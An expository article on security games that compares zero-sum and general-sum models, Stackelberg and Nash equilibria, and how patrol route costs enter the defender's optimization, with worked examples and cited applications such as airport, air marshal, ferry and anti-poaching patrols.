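# Zero-sum and general-sum security games, and how the defender's path costs change the equilibrium

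## Players, payoffs and the two kinds of equilibrium

A security game is a mathematical model of a guarding problem. The defender has a few patrols and more sites than they can cover, and the attacker picks a site to hit. Each side's best plan depends on the other's, so the problem belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, dates the first applications to real security problems to 2006.

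In the standard version, the payoffs depend only on which site the attacker hits and whether a patrol was protecting it, so moving patrols is free. Real patrols use fuel and working hours. A defender who counts those costs no longer has interests exactly opposed to the attacker's, because the attacker gains nothing when a police car uses more petrol. The question is how this affects the best patrol plan and the attack that follows.

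Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program built on such a game since August 2007 to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a related program in October 2009 to assign marshals to flights. Wildlife patrols in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park have used a third system against poachers.

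All these programs produce random schedules because an attacker who can watch a fixed timetable will strike in the gaps. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) opens with this point. Jain and colleagues observe that a uniform lottery wastes patrols on unimportant sites, and that weighting the lottery by each site's value still ignores an attacker who will look at the weights and adjust. People are also bad at making up random sequences by hand. The model therefore produces a set of probabilities that account for the attacker's reaction, and a computer draws each day's schedule from them.

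### Targets, routes and coverage

A target is a site that the attacker can hit. It is covered if a patrol protects it and uncovered otherwise. A patrol route, often called a schedule in the literature, is a patrol's complete plan of movement together with the set of targets it covers. For an air marshal, a route is a tour of flights that starts and ends in the same city.

For security games played on the ground, modellers usually represent the map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In *MLN-EIGS* (2026), where police try to intercept a fleeing attacker, the nodes are road intersections and the edges are one-way stretches of road. To include time, modellers usually copy the map once for every time step and link a place in one copy to a place in the next only if a patrol could get there in time, as Xu (2016) describes in *The Mysteries of Security Games*. A route is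 then a path through the copies, and speed limits and rough terrain are represented by missing links.

The number of patrol routes grows quickly with the number of time steps. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý et al., 2025) builds a game on a seven-by-seven grid from elephant tracking data in Cameroon's Lobéké National Park. In this game, a single patrol has 9,075 possible routes over seven time steps and 41,479 over eight.

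A pure strategy is one definite plan, which is a target for the attacker and a choice of route for every patrol for the defender. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. The defender's mixed strategy gives each target a coverage probability, the chance that some patrol covers it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three targets. The defender chooses with equal probability between a plan that covers the first and second targets and one that covers the second and third, so the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

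### Four payoffs for each target

The standard model needs four numbers per target $t$. The defender gets $U_d^c(t)$ if the attacker hits $t$ while it is covered and $U_d^u(t)$ if it is uncovered. The attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$ or $U_a^u(t)$ in the same two cases. The only restriction is that coverage must help the defender and hurt the attacker, so $U_d^c(t) > U_d^u(t)$ and $U_a^u(t) > U_a^c(t)$. Jain and colleagues illustrate with these values for one target:

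| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the coverage probability of $t$ is $c_t$, an attack on $t$ gives the two players expected payoffs of

$$U_d(t) = c_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t), \qquad U_a(t) = c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t).$$

If the attacker is also mixing, each player's payoff is the average of these over the targets, weighted by the probability of attack. With the numbers above, the defender expects $25c_t - 20$ and the attacker $30 - 40c_t$. Covering the target half the time leaves the defender at −7.5 and the attacker at 10. At three-quarters coverage the attacker's expected payoff falls to zero, and an attacker who can also stay at home no longer gains by coming. (Modellers allow for staying at home by adding a dummy target.)

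These formulas leave out many details. For example, if the attacker hits an unguarded terminal 1, the defender loses the same amount whether the guards were at terminal 2 or terminal 3, and however far they drove to get there.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side loses the other gains. In a security game, this means $U_d^c(t) + U_a^c(t) = 0$ and $U_d^u(t) + U_a^u(t) = 0$ for every target. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to zero. The table above is general-sum because its columns add up to −5 and 10. Changing the attacker's payoffs to −5 and 20 would make it zero-sum.

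The players' payoffs can fail to sum to zero for many reasons. A captured attacker may still value the publicity, for instance. Attack cost is another reason. Whatever the defender does, the attacker spends money on explosives and travel and months on preparation, and the defender gains none of it.

### Hidden patrols and observed patrols

A player's best response is a plan that gives the highest expected payoff against what the other player is doing. The attacker can easily find one by computing $U_a(t)$ for every target and choosing a target with the largest value. The defender's is harder to find. Xu shows that it is a feasible plan that covers the most total weight, where each target's weight is the probability that it is attacked times the defender's gain from covering it. Finding this plan can be a hard computation when there are thousands of routes to choose from.

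In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their strategies without seeing each other's, and neither can gain by deviating alone. It fits situations where the patrol policy is hidden, as with plainclothes police, or where the attacker does not try to observe it.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first, and the attacker sees it and best responds, breaking any ties in the defender's favour. This fits an attacker who can watch long enough to learn the patrol probabilities but must plan the attack before the day's patrol is drawn. The equilibrium is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a large company that could anticipate how a smaller rival would react. In the simple version in Salas (2024), *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, the leading company earns an eighth more than it would if both companies chose at the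 same time.

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game that is not a security game to show how far apart the two equilibria can be. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, the row player picks a, because it beats b whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is c, and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits publicly to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the column player expects 0.5 from either column, the tie-breaking rule selects d, and the row player gets 2.5 on average. The row player does better by committing to sometimes play the worse row because the commitment changes the column player's choice.

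The tie-breaking rule favours the leader but adds very little to the leader's payoff. If the row player chose b with probability 0.51, the column player would strictly prefer d and the row player would still get 2.49. Without the rule, the row player's payoff would approach 2.5 as that probability fell towards one half but never reach it, so there would be no exact optimum. The main reason for the rule is to guarantee an exact optimum.

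The two equilibria also require the players to know different things. In the Stackelberg version, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker needs to know only the patrol probabilities. In the Nash version, the attacker cannot see those probabilities and must infer them from the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues think is much harder to justify in practice. An attacker may also see more than either version allows. In *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, Vorobeychik, An and colleagues let the attacker watch where the patrol is at each moment before deciding when to strike, because a coast guard ship is easy to spot.

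The remaining concept, the minimax strategy, minimizes a player's worst-case expected loss and requires no assumption about what the other player wants. It suits a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's aims, or who knows that the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss. In the second case the game is zero-sum, so minimax, Nash and strong Stackelberg strategies all give the same payoffs and can be computed by linear programming.

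Korzhyk and colleagues count payoffs rather than losses, so they call this cautious strategy "maximin" and reserve "minimax" for the strategy that minimizes the opponent's best payoff. Outside zero-sum games the two can differ. In one of their examples, the attacker values three targets equally, but the defender gains different amounts from capturing the attacker at each. The minimax strategy covers each target a third of the time, while the maximin strategy covers them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

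### Adding the cost of the route

Path cost is what the defender pays to travel a patrol route, regardless of what the attacker does. It includes fuel, wages, wear on vehicles and the difficulty of the terrain. Vorobeychik and colleagues assign a cost to each edge of the graph, so a stretch that needs a boat or a helicopter can cost more than one a patrol can drive. The cost of a route is the sum of its edge costs. Krever and colleagues put the cost of ranger patrols at about $1.17 per kilometre.

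With path costs, the defender's payoff takes this form:

*defender's payoff = − (loss from the attack) − (cost of the chosen route).*

Write $r$ for the defender's plan, $k(r)$ for its cost and $L(r,t)$ for the loss when the attacker hits $t$. In the four-payoff notation $L(r,t)$ equals $-U_d^c(t)$ if $r$ covers $t$ and $-U_d^u(t)$ if it does not, and a negative loss is a gain. If the defender chooses plan $r$ with probability $x_r$ and the attacker hits $t$ with probability $a_t$, the defender's expected payoff is

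$$-\sum_{r}\sum_{t} x_r\,a_t\,L(r,t)\;-\;\sum_r x_r\,k(r).$$

The second sum does not depend on the attack probabilities, so the defender incurs it even when there is no attack. The attacker's payoff has no such term, so if the two sides' payoffs from the attack itself cancel exactly, their total payoff is $-k(r)$ instead of zero.

Once patrol routes have costs, coverage probabilities no longer tell the defender everything. Suppose sites A and B are next door to each other, and C and D are next door to each other across town. A patrol that visits A and B on half the days and C and D on the other half covers every site half the time. A patrol that alternates between A with C and B with D gives the same coverage, but it has to cross town in the middle of every shift. The attacker cares only about coverage and so is indifferent between the two policies, but the second costs the defender more.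 In a hidden-patrol model, the attacker also has to reason from the defender's payoffs, which now include fuel costs.

Once the defender's route cost is counted, the payoffs no longer sum to zero. The attacker cannot affect that cost, however, so it is unclear whether the game still behaves like a zero-sum one. It is also unclear whether a defender whose route cost rises with distance does better by announcing the patrol probabilities, and whether movement should be part of the payoff or simply capped by a budget. These questions would matter little if route costs were tiny compared with the losses from an attack in games built on real maps and values.

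## The case for a zero-sum model

Defenders rarely know what an attacker wants, but they can usually estimate roughly how much an attack on each site would hurt them. A zero-sum model needs only this estimate, because it sets the attacker's payoff equal to the defender's loss. Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, similarly argue that a patroller who cannot tell where the attacker will strike should minimize the largest harm the attacker can cause, a deliberately pessimistic approach. According to Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues (2017), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games*, most of the literature assumes that the attacker makes the exact best response to the defender's actual strategy.

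The zero-sum model is also old. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) traces the first security game to John von Neumann's Hide and Seek, which was zero-sum.

### One linear program

A linear program is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a sum of variables, each multiplied by a constant, subject to constraints of the same simple form. Standard software solves very large ones. With $x_r$ as the probability of the defender's plan $r$ and $L(r,t)$ as the loss when the attacker hits $t$ against that plan, the defender's minimax strategy is the solution of

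$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_r x_r\,L(r,t)\le v \quad\text{for every target } t,\\
& \sum_r x_r = 1,\qquad x_r\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side of the first constraint is the expected loss if the attacker hits $t$. Since $v$ must be at least this loss for every target, minimizing $v$ minimizes the worst-case loss.

A two-site example shows the program at work. One guard can protect either a near site, where a successful attack costs the defender 6, or a far site, where it costs 12. An attack on the guarded site does no damage. The defender's losses are:

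| | Attack near | Attack far |
|---|---|---|
| Guard near | 0 | 12 |
| Guard far | 6 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability of guarding the near site. An attack there succeeds when the guard is away, so the expected loss is $6(1-p)$. An attack on the far site succeeds when the guard is at the near one, so the expected loss is $12p$. The program becomes: minimize $v$ subject to $6(1-p)\le v$ and $12p\le v$. As $p$ grows, the near-site loss falls and the far-site loss rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

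$$6-6p=12p,\qquad p=\tfrac13,\qquad v=12\cdot\tfrac13=4 .$$

The guard should be at the near site a third of the time and at the far site two thirds of the time.

If the attacker hits the near site with probability $a$, the defender expects to lose $12(1-a)$ by guarding near and $6a$ by guarding far. The attacker wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, which again happens when they are equal. Setting $12-12a=6a$ gives $a=\tfrac23$ and a loss of 4 either way. The attacker chooses the less valuable near site two times out of three because the guard is usually at the far one. A solver returns these attack probabilities along with the patrol, since they are the program's dual variables. Each one is the rate at which $v$ would change if the corresponding constraint were slightly looser.

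The defender can therefore keep the expected loss to at most 4, and the attacker can make it at least 4, so neither can do better. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020) state in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v^*$ such that one player can secure an average gain of at least $v^*$ whatever the other does, and the other can keep the average loss to at most $v^*$.

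Simpler rules do worse. A guard who always stands at the far site loses 6, and so does one who tosses a fair coin. A lottery weighted by value is optimal with these two sites, but not in general. If a third site worth 3 is added, the program leaves it unguarded because the attacker can already get 4 elsewhere, and the loss stays at 4. A value-weighted lottery would send the guard there one day in seven and raise the expected loss at the far site to about 5.1.

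All of this still holds if the payoffs sum to a constant other than zero. In *MLN-EIGS*, the defender's payoff is the chance of intercepting the attacker and the attacker's is the chance of escape, so they always add up to one. Subtracting one from every attacker payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferences, so the defender's problem is again a linear program of this form.

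The number of possible plans can be enormous, and much of the research is about avoiding a full list of them. In *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, Tsai, Yin and colleagues place police checkpoints on a network, with the Seoul subway as their test case. Their program has one probability for each link instead of one for each combination of checkpoints. It is exact for a single checkpoint and approximate for several. If there is one entry point and one target, and the smallest set of links that every route must cross has $k$ links, the police can put $r$ checkpoints on a random selection of those links and catch the attacker with probability at least $r/k$. They cannot do better, because the attacker can choose at random among $k$ routes that share no links.

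### Any attacker, watching or not

Suppose the attacker in the two-site example has a grudge against the owner of the near site and does not care about damage. The defender's expected loss is still 4. It is also 4 if the attacker picks a site by tossing a coin, and 0 if the attacker does not attack. With more sites, some attacks would give the defender an expected loss below $v$, but none would give one above it. These figures are averages, and the defender can lose 12 in a single attack if the guard is at the wrong site.

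John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning for a patrol moving around a network in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*. They plan against an omniscient attacker, who knows the patrol's probabilities and current position, so the capture probability they compute is a lower bound on the probability of capturing any other attacker.

The defender also doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching. If the defender announces a patrol policy, the attacker picks the target that maximizes the attacker's own payoff, which in a zero-sum game is the defender's loss. The defender therefore gets the worst-case payoff of any announced policy, so the best one to announce is a minimax strategy. If the policy is hidden, the defender's Nash strategy is also a minimax strategy. The tie-breaking rule in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium makes no difference, because targets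 that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues add that equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable, so if there are several, the defender can play a strategy from any of them and the attacker a strategy from any other, and the pair is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

This equivalence covers an attacker who knows the patrol policy, but not one who can also see where the guard is on the day. That attacker would always hit the unguarded site. Under the one-third, two-thirds policy, the defender would lose 12 on a third of days and 6 on the rest, an average of 8, and would do better by always guarding the far site and losing 6. Most zero-sum models rule out such an attacker. Fang, Jiang and Tambe (2013) do so in *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources*, arguing that an attacker with limited means would find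 it difficult and risky to carry out a plan that changes with each new observation.

### Movement as a limit on routes

A zero-sum model can account for the time patrols take to travel between sites. The program ranges over the plans $r$ that the defender can carry out, so a modeller can include distance by excluding plans that would require patrols to move faster than they can.

Speed is the usual limit on a patrol's movement. Fang and colleagues plan routes for patrol boats that escort ferries, and allow each boat only the moves its top speed permits. Behnezhad and colleagues set the same kind of limit, and add that their method could also handle obstacles and speed limits that vary from place to place.

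A requirement to return to base also removes routes. The scheduling problem for US air marshals was considerably harder than the one at Los Angeles airport because, as *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains, each marshal's patrol must be a cycle.

John and colleagues give each site an attack duration, and the patrol catches the attacker only if it arrives before that time is up. If an attack on a site takes less time than the patrol needs to get there from the farthest site, the attacker can wait until the patrol is at the farthest site and never be caught. If the patrol can loop through every site within the shortest attack duration, it always catches the attacker by repeating the loop, so it doesn't need to randomize.

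Mellor and colleagues treat travel as time lost from searching. When travel takes no time, their patroller should divide effort among the sites in inverse proportion to the rate at which a search there detects an attacker. With detection rates of one and two per hour, for example, two thirds of the effort goes to the site with the lower rate, and the expected time to detection is an hour and a half at both. When travel takes time, the order of visits also matters. If the sites lie in a line, the best back-and-forth sweep beats the best round trip that visits each site once.

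Speed limits also suggest a compact way to describe a patrol. Fang and colleagues record only the probability that a boat moves from one point to another during each time step, and call these probabilities flows. With ten points and ten time steps, one boat has up to ten billion routes but only about a thousand flows. The flows keep all the relevant information because the attacker in their model strikes at a single moment, and the flows determine the chance that a boat is nearby at that moment.

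In all these models, a long route is worse for the defender only because it takes more time. Two routes that fit into the shift and give the same protection are equally good, even if one burns ten times as much fuel. Such ties do occur. Fang and colleagues find that their ferry game has multiple equilibria, and they choose among the optimal patrols by how well these perform when the attacker can strike only at certain times. A fuel budget could be added as another constraint on which routes are allowed.

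### Layered graphs

Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) generalize this idea in *Layered Graph Security Games*. They criticize earlier security games for letting the attacker "teleport" to the target. In their games, both players choose a path through a layered graph, whose nodes are divided into ordered layers with links running only from one layer to the next. One example is a street map copied once for every time step. A separate function specifies which pairs of links are close enough for the defender to intercept the attacker. The game is zero-sum, and how hard it is to solve depends on what happens after an interception.

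Under *linear* utilities, interceptions add up. The example is a speeding driver whom the police can fine again and again. The payoff is a sum over pairs of links, one from each player's path, so the expected payoff depends only on the two players' flows. If the defender uses link $i$ with probability $f_i$ and the attacker uses link $j$ with probability $g_j$, the attacker expects

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,Q_{ij},$$

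where $Q_{ij}$ is the attacker's payoff from that pair of links. Finding the defender's best flow is a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the graph, however many paths run through it. A Nash equilibrium can therefore be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph.

Under *binary* utilities, a single interception stops the attacker, who collects the target's value only by avoiding the defender along the whole path. This describes an arrest better than a fine, and Černý and colleagues consider it the more suitable model for security. However, flows no longer determine payoffs, as their small example shows. The attacker passes two forks and goes up or down at each. The defender takes either the upper link at both forks or the lower link at both, with equal probability. An attacker who goes up twice or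 down twice, each half the time, escapes with probability one half. An attacker who chooses independently at each fork, with equal probability, has the same flows but escapes only a quarter of the time, because going up once and down once always meets the defender. To escape half the time, the attacker must make the second choice depend on the first, and flows do not record that dependence.

With binary utilities, finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is finding one player's best response to a known strategy. No known method solves every large case of such problems in a reasonable time, so Černý and colleagues use a double-oracle algorithm. It starts with a few paths for each side and solves that small game as a linear program. Then it finds each side's best reply among all possible paths, adds those replies and solves the game again, repeating until neither side can gain more than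 a small tolerance by switching.

The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid and on maps of Lower Manhattan (87 nodes), Minnewaska State Park in New York State (138) and the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut (721). The equilibria used a tiny fraction of the available paths, which is why the algorithm could solve games that a linear program over the full list of paths could not. The size of a game was a poor guide to how hard it was to solve. In the park, where the attacker was a poacher and the animals were clustered around four random habitats, giving both sides more time made some games easier to solve, because the attacker could then reach a rich habitat and almost always went there. This effect disappeared under a formula in which animal density did not rise sharply right next to a habitat.

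The Bakhmut game shows that a zero-sum model can account for the time an attacker spends moving. The attacker is a supply convoy heading for the front, and its payoff shrinks with every time step before it arrives. The game remains zero-sum because the defender gains exactly as much from the delay as the convoy loses.

### An attacker who chooses when and for how long

In *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses where to strike, when to begin and how long to stay. The attacker collects a reward for every time slot at the site and incurs a penalty if the patrol arrives. The defender tries to minimize the attacker's best expected total. Yang and colleagues call the weights on the map's links travelling costs, but these are numbers of time slots and do not appear in either player's payoff.

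If there is no penalty for being caught, an attacker has no reason to leave before the patrol arrives, so the outcome depends on how long that takes. Suppose each site gives the attacker a constant reward per slot and the attacker strikes just after the patrol has left. The attacker then picks the site where the reward per slot times the expected wait for the patrol's return is largest. If every move takes one slot, the patrol should visit each site in proportion to its reward. With two sites worth 6 and 12 per slot, and a patrol that can also stay where it is, the sites would get one third and two thirds of the visits, and the attacker would expect 18 from either one.

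The best patrol is different if the attacker knows the policy but never learns the patrol's position. A fixed circuit through all the sites is then optimal when every move takes one slot and the map allows such a circuit. Large penalties favour randomness, because even a small chance of capture deters the attacker. Between these extremes the defender's problem is not convex in general, so a search can get stuck at a patrol that is only locally best. Yang and colleagues therefore use heuristics that balance short return times against unpredictability.

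### The objection that real games are not zero-sum

The US Coast Guard has used Fang and colleagues' zero-sum ferry program since April 2013. Korzhyk and colleagues had written in 2011 that security games "are not zero-sum in deployed applications", which was true of their examples, the programs for Los Angeles airport and the air marshals. Fang and colleagues assumed a zero-sum game after talking to experts in the field, and they justify the assumption by saying that the defender counts it a bigger success to prevent a more damaging attack. That describes the defender's values well enough, but the Coast Guard's use of the program is not evidence that attackers rank ferries the same way.

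The zero-sum guarantee does not depend on the attacker's values. The only payoffs in the constraint $\sum_r x_r L(r,t)\le v$ are the defender's losses, so the guarantee holds whether the attacker wants publicity, revenge, ransom or the most damage. The zero-sum model can therefore be used to compute a safe patrol even if it does not describe what the attacker wants.

A zero-sum model guarantees the defender the best worst-case result only if the modeller builds the game from the defender's losses. In Korzhyk and colleagues' game, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from a capture, depending on the target. The maximin coverage guarantees the defender an expected 6/11 wherever the attack comes. A zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs gives equal coverage, which guarantees only 1/3.

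A guarantee that holds against every attacker also gives up what the defender could gain by knowing the attacker. John and colleagues plan against an omniscient attacker, but they accept that modeling an attacker's payoffs is important when the motives are well understood. In the two-site example, a defender who knew that the attacker would only ever hit the near site could post the guard there every day and reduce the expected loss from 4 to 0. If the defender were wrong, the attacker could hit the unguarded far site and the loss would be 12.

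## The case for letting the two sides value targets differently

A poacher who kills an elephant earns the price of its tusks, while the park loses the tourism revenue the elephant would have brought in. Krever and colleagues calculate both amounts for their security game in Lobéké National Park. Two 100-pound tusks, at $26 a kilogram on the Cameroonian black market, are worth about $2,350 to the poacher. The park loses $22,966, which they estimate is one elephant's tourism value over a year.

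This tenfold gap would not matter much by itself. If every elephant were worth $2,350 to the poacher and $22,966 to the park, both would rank the herds in the same order, and multiplying the poacher's payoffs by about ten would make them cancel out the park's. Krever and colleagues acknowledge that the two prices only rescale the payoffs and hardly affect the equilibrium. A general-sum model is needed when the ratio between the two sides' values changes from one target to the next. For example, a few old bulls may be worth more to the poacher because they carry more ivory, while a larger herd of females and calves may be worth more to the park because tour buses stop to see it.

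In the Lobéké game, the ratio changes because the poacher has to get away. Each target $i$ has a score $s_i$ based on how often tracked elephants appeared there, and a distance $d_i$ from the Sangha River, the poacher's escape line. The values are

$$\text{attacker: } s_i\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{d_{\max}-d_i}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}\right),\qquad \text{defender: } -s_i,$$

where $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances and $\alpha$ sets how much proximity matters. Krever and colleagues use $\alpha=1$, so the target nearest the river is worth twice its score to the poacher, one halfway is worth one and a half times its score, and the farthest is worth just its score. The park's loss does not depend on the river at all. Their game in Manhattan's Chinatown has the same structure, with the Brooklyn Bridge as the escape point and $\alpha=0.5$.

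Suppose the near site in the two-site example is next to the attacker's escape road, which doubles its value to the attacker. Both sites are then worth 12 to the attacker, while the defender still loses 6 at the near site and 12 at the far one. The zero-sum patrol guards the near site a third of the time, so the attacker expects 8 from the near site and 4 from the far one, and always attacks the near one. The defender loses 4 on average, as the zero-sum model guaranteed. But a defender who knows the attacker's values can guard the near site just under half the time. The attacker still slightly prefers the near site, and the defender loses only about 3.

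If the defender is wrong about those values and the attacker cares only about damage, the attacker will respond to the even split by attacking the far site, and the defender will lose 6.

In a general-sum game, the same change can help both sides. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of an attacker who switches from a heavily defended, very sensitive target to an undefended one that matters little to the defender. Some security problems have exactly opposed payoffs. Xu gives the example of ticket inspection on a metro, where a fine is the evader's loss and the operator's gain, and an unpaid fare is the reverse.

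### One linear program for each target

To steer the attacker in this way, the defender needs to know which target the attacker will choose under each patrol policy. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, describe the standard method, which tries every possible answer in turn. For each target $t^*$, the defender finds the best policy among those that make $t^*$ a best response for the attacker. If $U_d(r,t)$ and $U_a(r,t)$ are the payoffs when the defender uses plan $r$ and the attacker hits $t$, the program for $t^*$ is

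$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_r x_r\,U_d(r,t^*)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_r x_r\,U_a(r,t)\le \sum_r x_r\,U_a(r,t^*)\quad\text{for every target } t,\\
& \sum_r x_r=1,\qquad x_r\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the first constraint, the attacker does not prefer any other target to $t^*$. If the attacker would never choose $t^*$ under any policy, the program has no solution and the defender drops that program. The best of the remaining solutions is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

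The two-site example with the escape road needs two programs. Let $p$ be the probability of guarding the near site. To draw the attack to the near site, the defender minimizes $6(1-p)$ subject to $12p\le 12(1-p)$, which gives $p=\tfrac12$ and a loss of 3. To draw it to the far site, the defender minimizes $12p$ subject to $12(1-p)\le 12p$, which gives the same $p$ and a loss of 6. The defender chooses the first solution. The attacker is indifferent at $p=\tfrac12$, and the tie-breaking rule sends the attack to the near site.

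With $n$ targets, the general-sum game requires $n$ programs, while the zero-sum game requires one. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, shows how to merge the $n$ programs into one.

The number of variables can be a bigger problem than the number of programs. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical patrols on 100 targets. But if each patrol covers a single target, the program needs only the probability that each patrol goes to each target, which is 1,000 variables. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over complete assignments produces exactly those probabilities, and a fast method exists for finding it.

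This shortcut can fail when one patrol covers several targets. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One air marshal can fly either A and C or B and D, and another can fly either A and D or B and C. If each picks a tour by tossing a coin, each has a probability of one half of being on any given flight. Whichever tours they pick, the two marshals share one flight and leave another empty, yet the two probabilities for each flight add up to 1, as if it always had a marshal on board.

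Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr work out when a polynomial-time method exists:

| | One target per patrol | Up to two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable patrols | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Patrols with different options | polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The NP-hard cases remain NP-hard even when the game is zero-sum, so the difficulty comes from the patrol routes rather than the payoffs. Xu proves more generally that, for any fixed collection of defender plans, a polynomial-time method for solving all zero-sum games yields one for finding strong Stackelberg equilibria and the defender's best or worst Nash equilibrium, and vice versa. Letting the two sides value targets differently therefore does not move the problem into a harder class.

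In practice, the equilibrium takes much longer to compute when patrols have longer routes. For the Chinatown game, with three patrols and 23 targets, Krever and colleagues computed the Stackelberg equilibrium in 0.03 seconds when each patrol covered one target and in 838 seconds when a patrol could cover several.

Patrols that cover several targets also tend to produce many equilibria. These all give the defender the same payoff if the attacker responds as expected, but some are better than others if the attacker does not. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints*, by Wang, Guo and colleagues, gives an example with one patrol and three targets, where the defender loses 3, 3 or 6 if an attack on target 1, 2 or 3 succeeds. The patrol can cover targets 1 and 3 together, target 2 alone, or target 3 alone. Using each option a third of the time gives an expected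 loss of 2 at every target. If the patrol instead covers targets 1 and 3 together two thirds of the time and target 2 the rest, the expected loss at target 1 falls to 1 and the others stay at 2. An attacker who ends up at target 1 by mistake or for lack of an alternative then does less damage on average.

### Rescaling the attack

So far the attacker has seen the patrol probabilities. If they are hidden, a general-sum game may have several Nash equilibria. When each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair may not be an equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that security games do not have this problem, even when the payoffs do not sum to zero.

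Their proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which gives a zero-sum game, and then adjusts the attack probabilities to compensate. Let $\Delta_d(t)$ be what the defender gains from having $t$ covered when the attacker hits it, and $\Delta_a(t)$ what the attacker loses. If the defender changes the coverage probabilities from $c'$ to $c$ while the attacker hits $t$ with probability $a_t$, the defender gains

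$$\sum_t a_t\,(c_t-c'_t)\,\Delta_d(t).$$

In the zero-sum game, the same change against attack probabilities $\bar a_t$ gains the defender $\sum_t \bar a_t(c_t-c'_t)\Delta_a(t)$. Now set

$$\bar a_t=\lambda\,a_t\,\frac{\Delta_d(t)}{\Delta_a(t)},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The gain in the zero-sum game is then exactly $\lambda$ times the gain in the original, so the defender prefers the same patrols in both. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and the rescaling never adds or removes a target from the attacker's list. A patrol and an attack are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when the patrol and the rescaled attack are a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum one.

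In the two-site example with the escape road, a successful attack is worth 12 at either site in the zero-sum version, so the guard and the attacker each choose either site with probability one half. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the attack probabilities by $12/6$ and $12/12$, which gives two thirds and one third after normalizing, while the guard's probabilities don't change.

Several results follow from this link. Nash equilibria are interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game, so any Nash strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the attacker. The defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, so they depend on the attacker's values and not on the defender's. The attacker expects the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, but the defender may not. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender always covers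 the same target and expects either 1 or 2/3, depending on how an indifferent attacker chooses.

For interchangeable patrols that cover one target each, Korzhyk and colleagues also show that the defender's strategy is unique if no target gives the attacker exactly the equilibrium payoff when covered. If no target gives exactly that payoff when uncovered either, the attacker's strategy is also unique. The attacker then hits each target it uses with probability proportional to $1/\Delta_d(t)$, where $\Delta_d(t)$ is the defender's gain from having target $t$ covered when it is attacked. The attacker hits most often where coverage helps the defender least, because otherwise the defender would move the patrols.

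### When a patrol can skip a target

A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching would like one strategy that works in both cases. Korzhyk and colleagues show that a Stackelberg strategy works in both if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, meaning that a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also leave any of them out. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy.

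The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could force. The defender could start from a patrol that forces the lowest payoff and reduce coverage at the attacker's favourite targets until they were slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker would still choose among the same favourites, but these would have more coverage than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy, so the defender would do better. The defender can reduce coverage this way only if patrols can skip targets.

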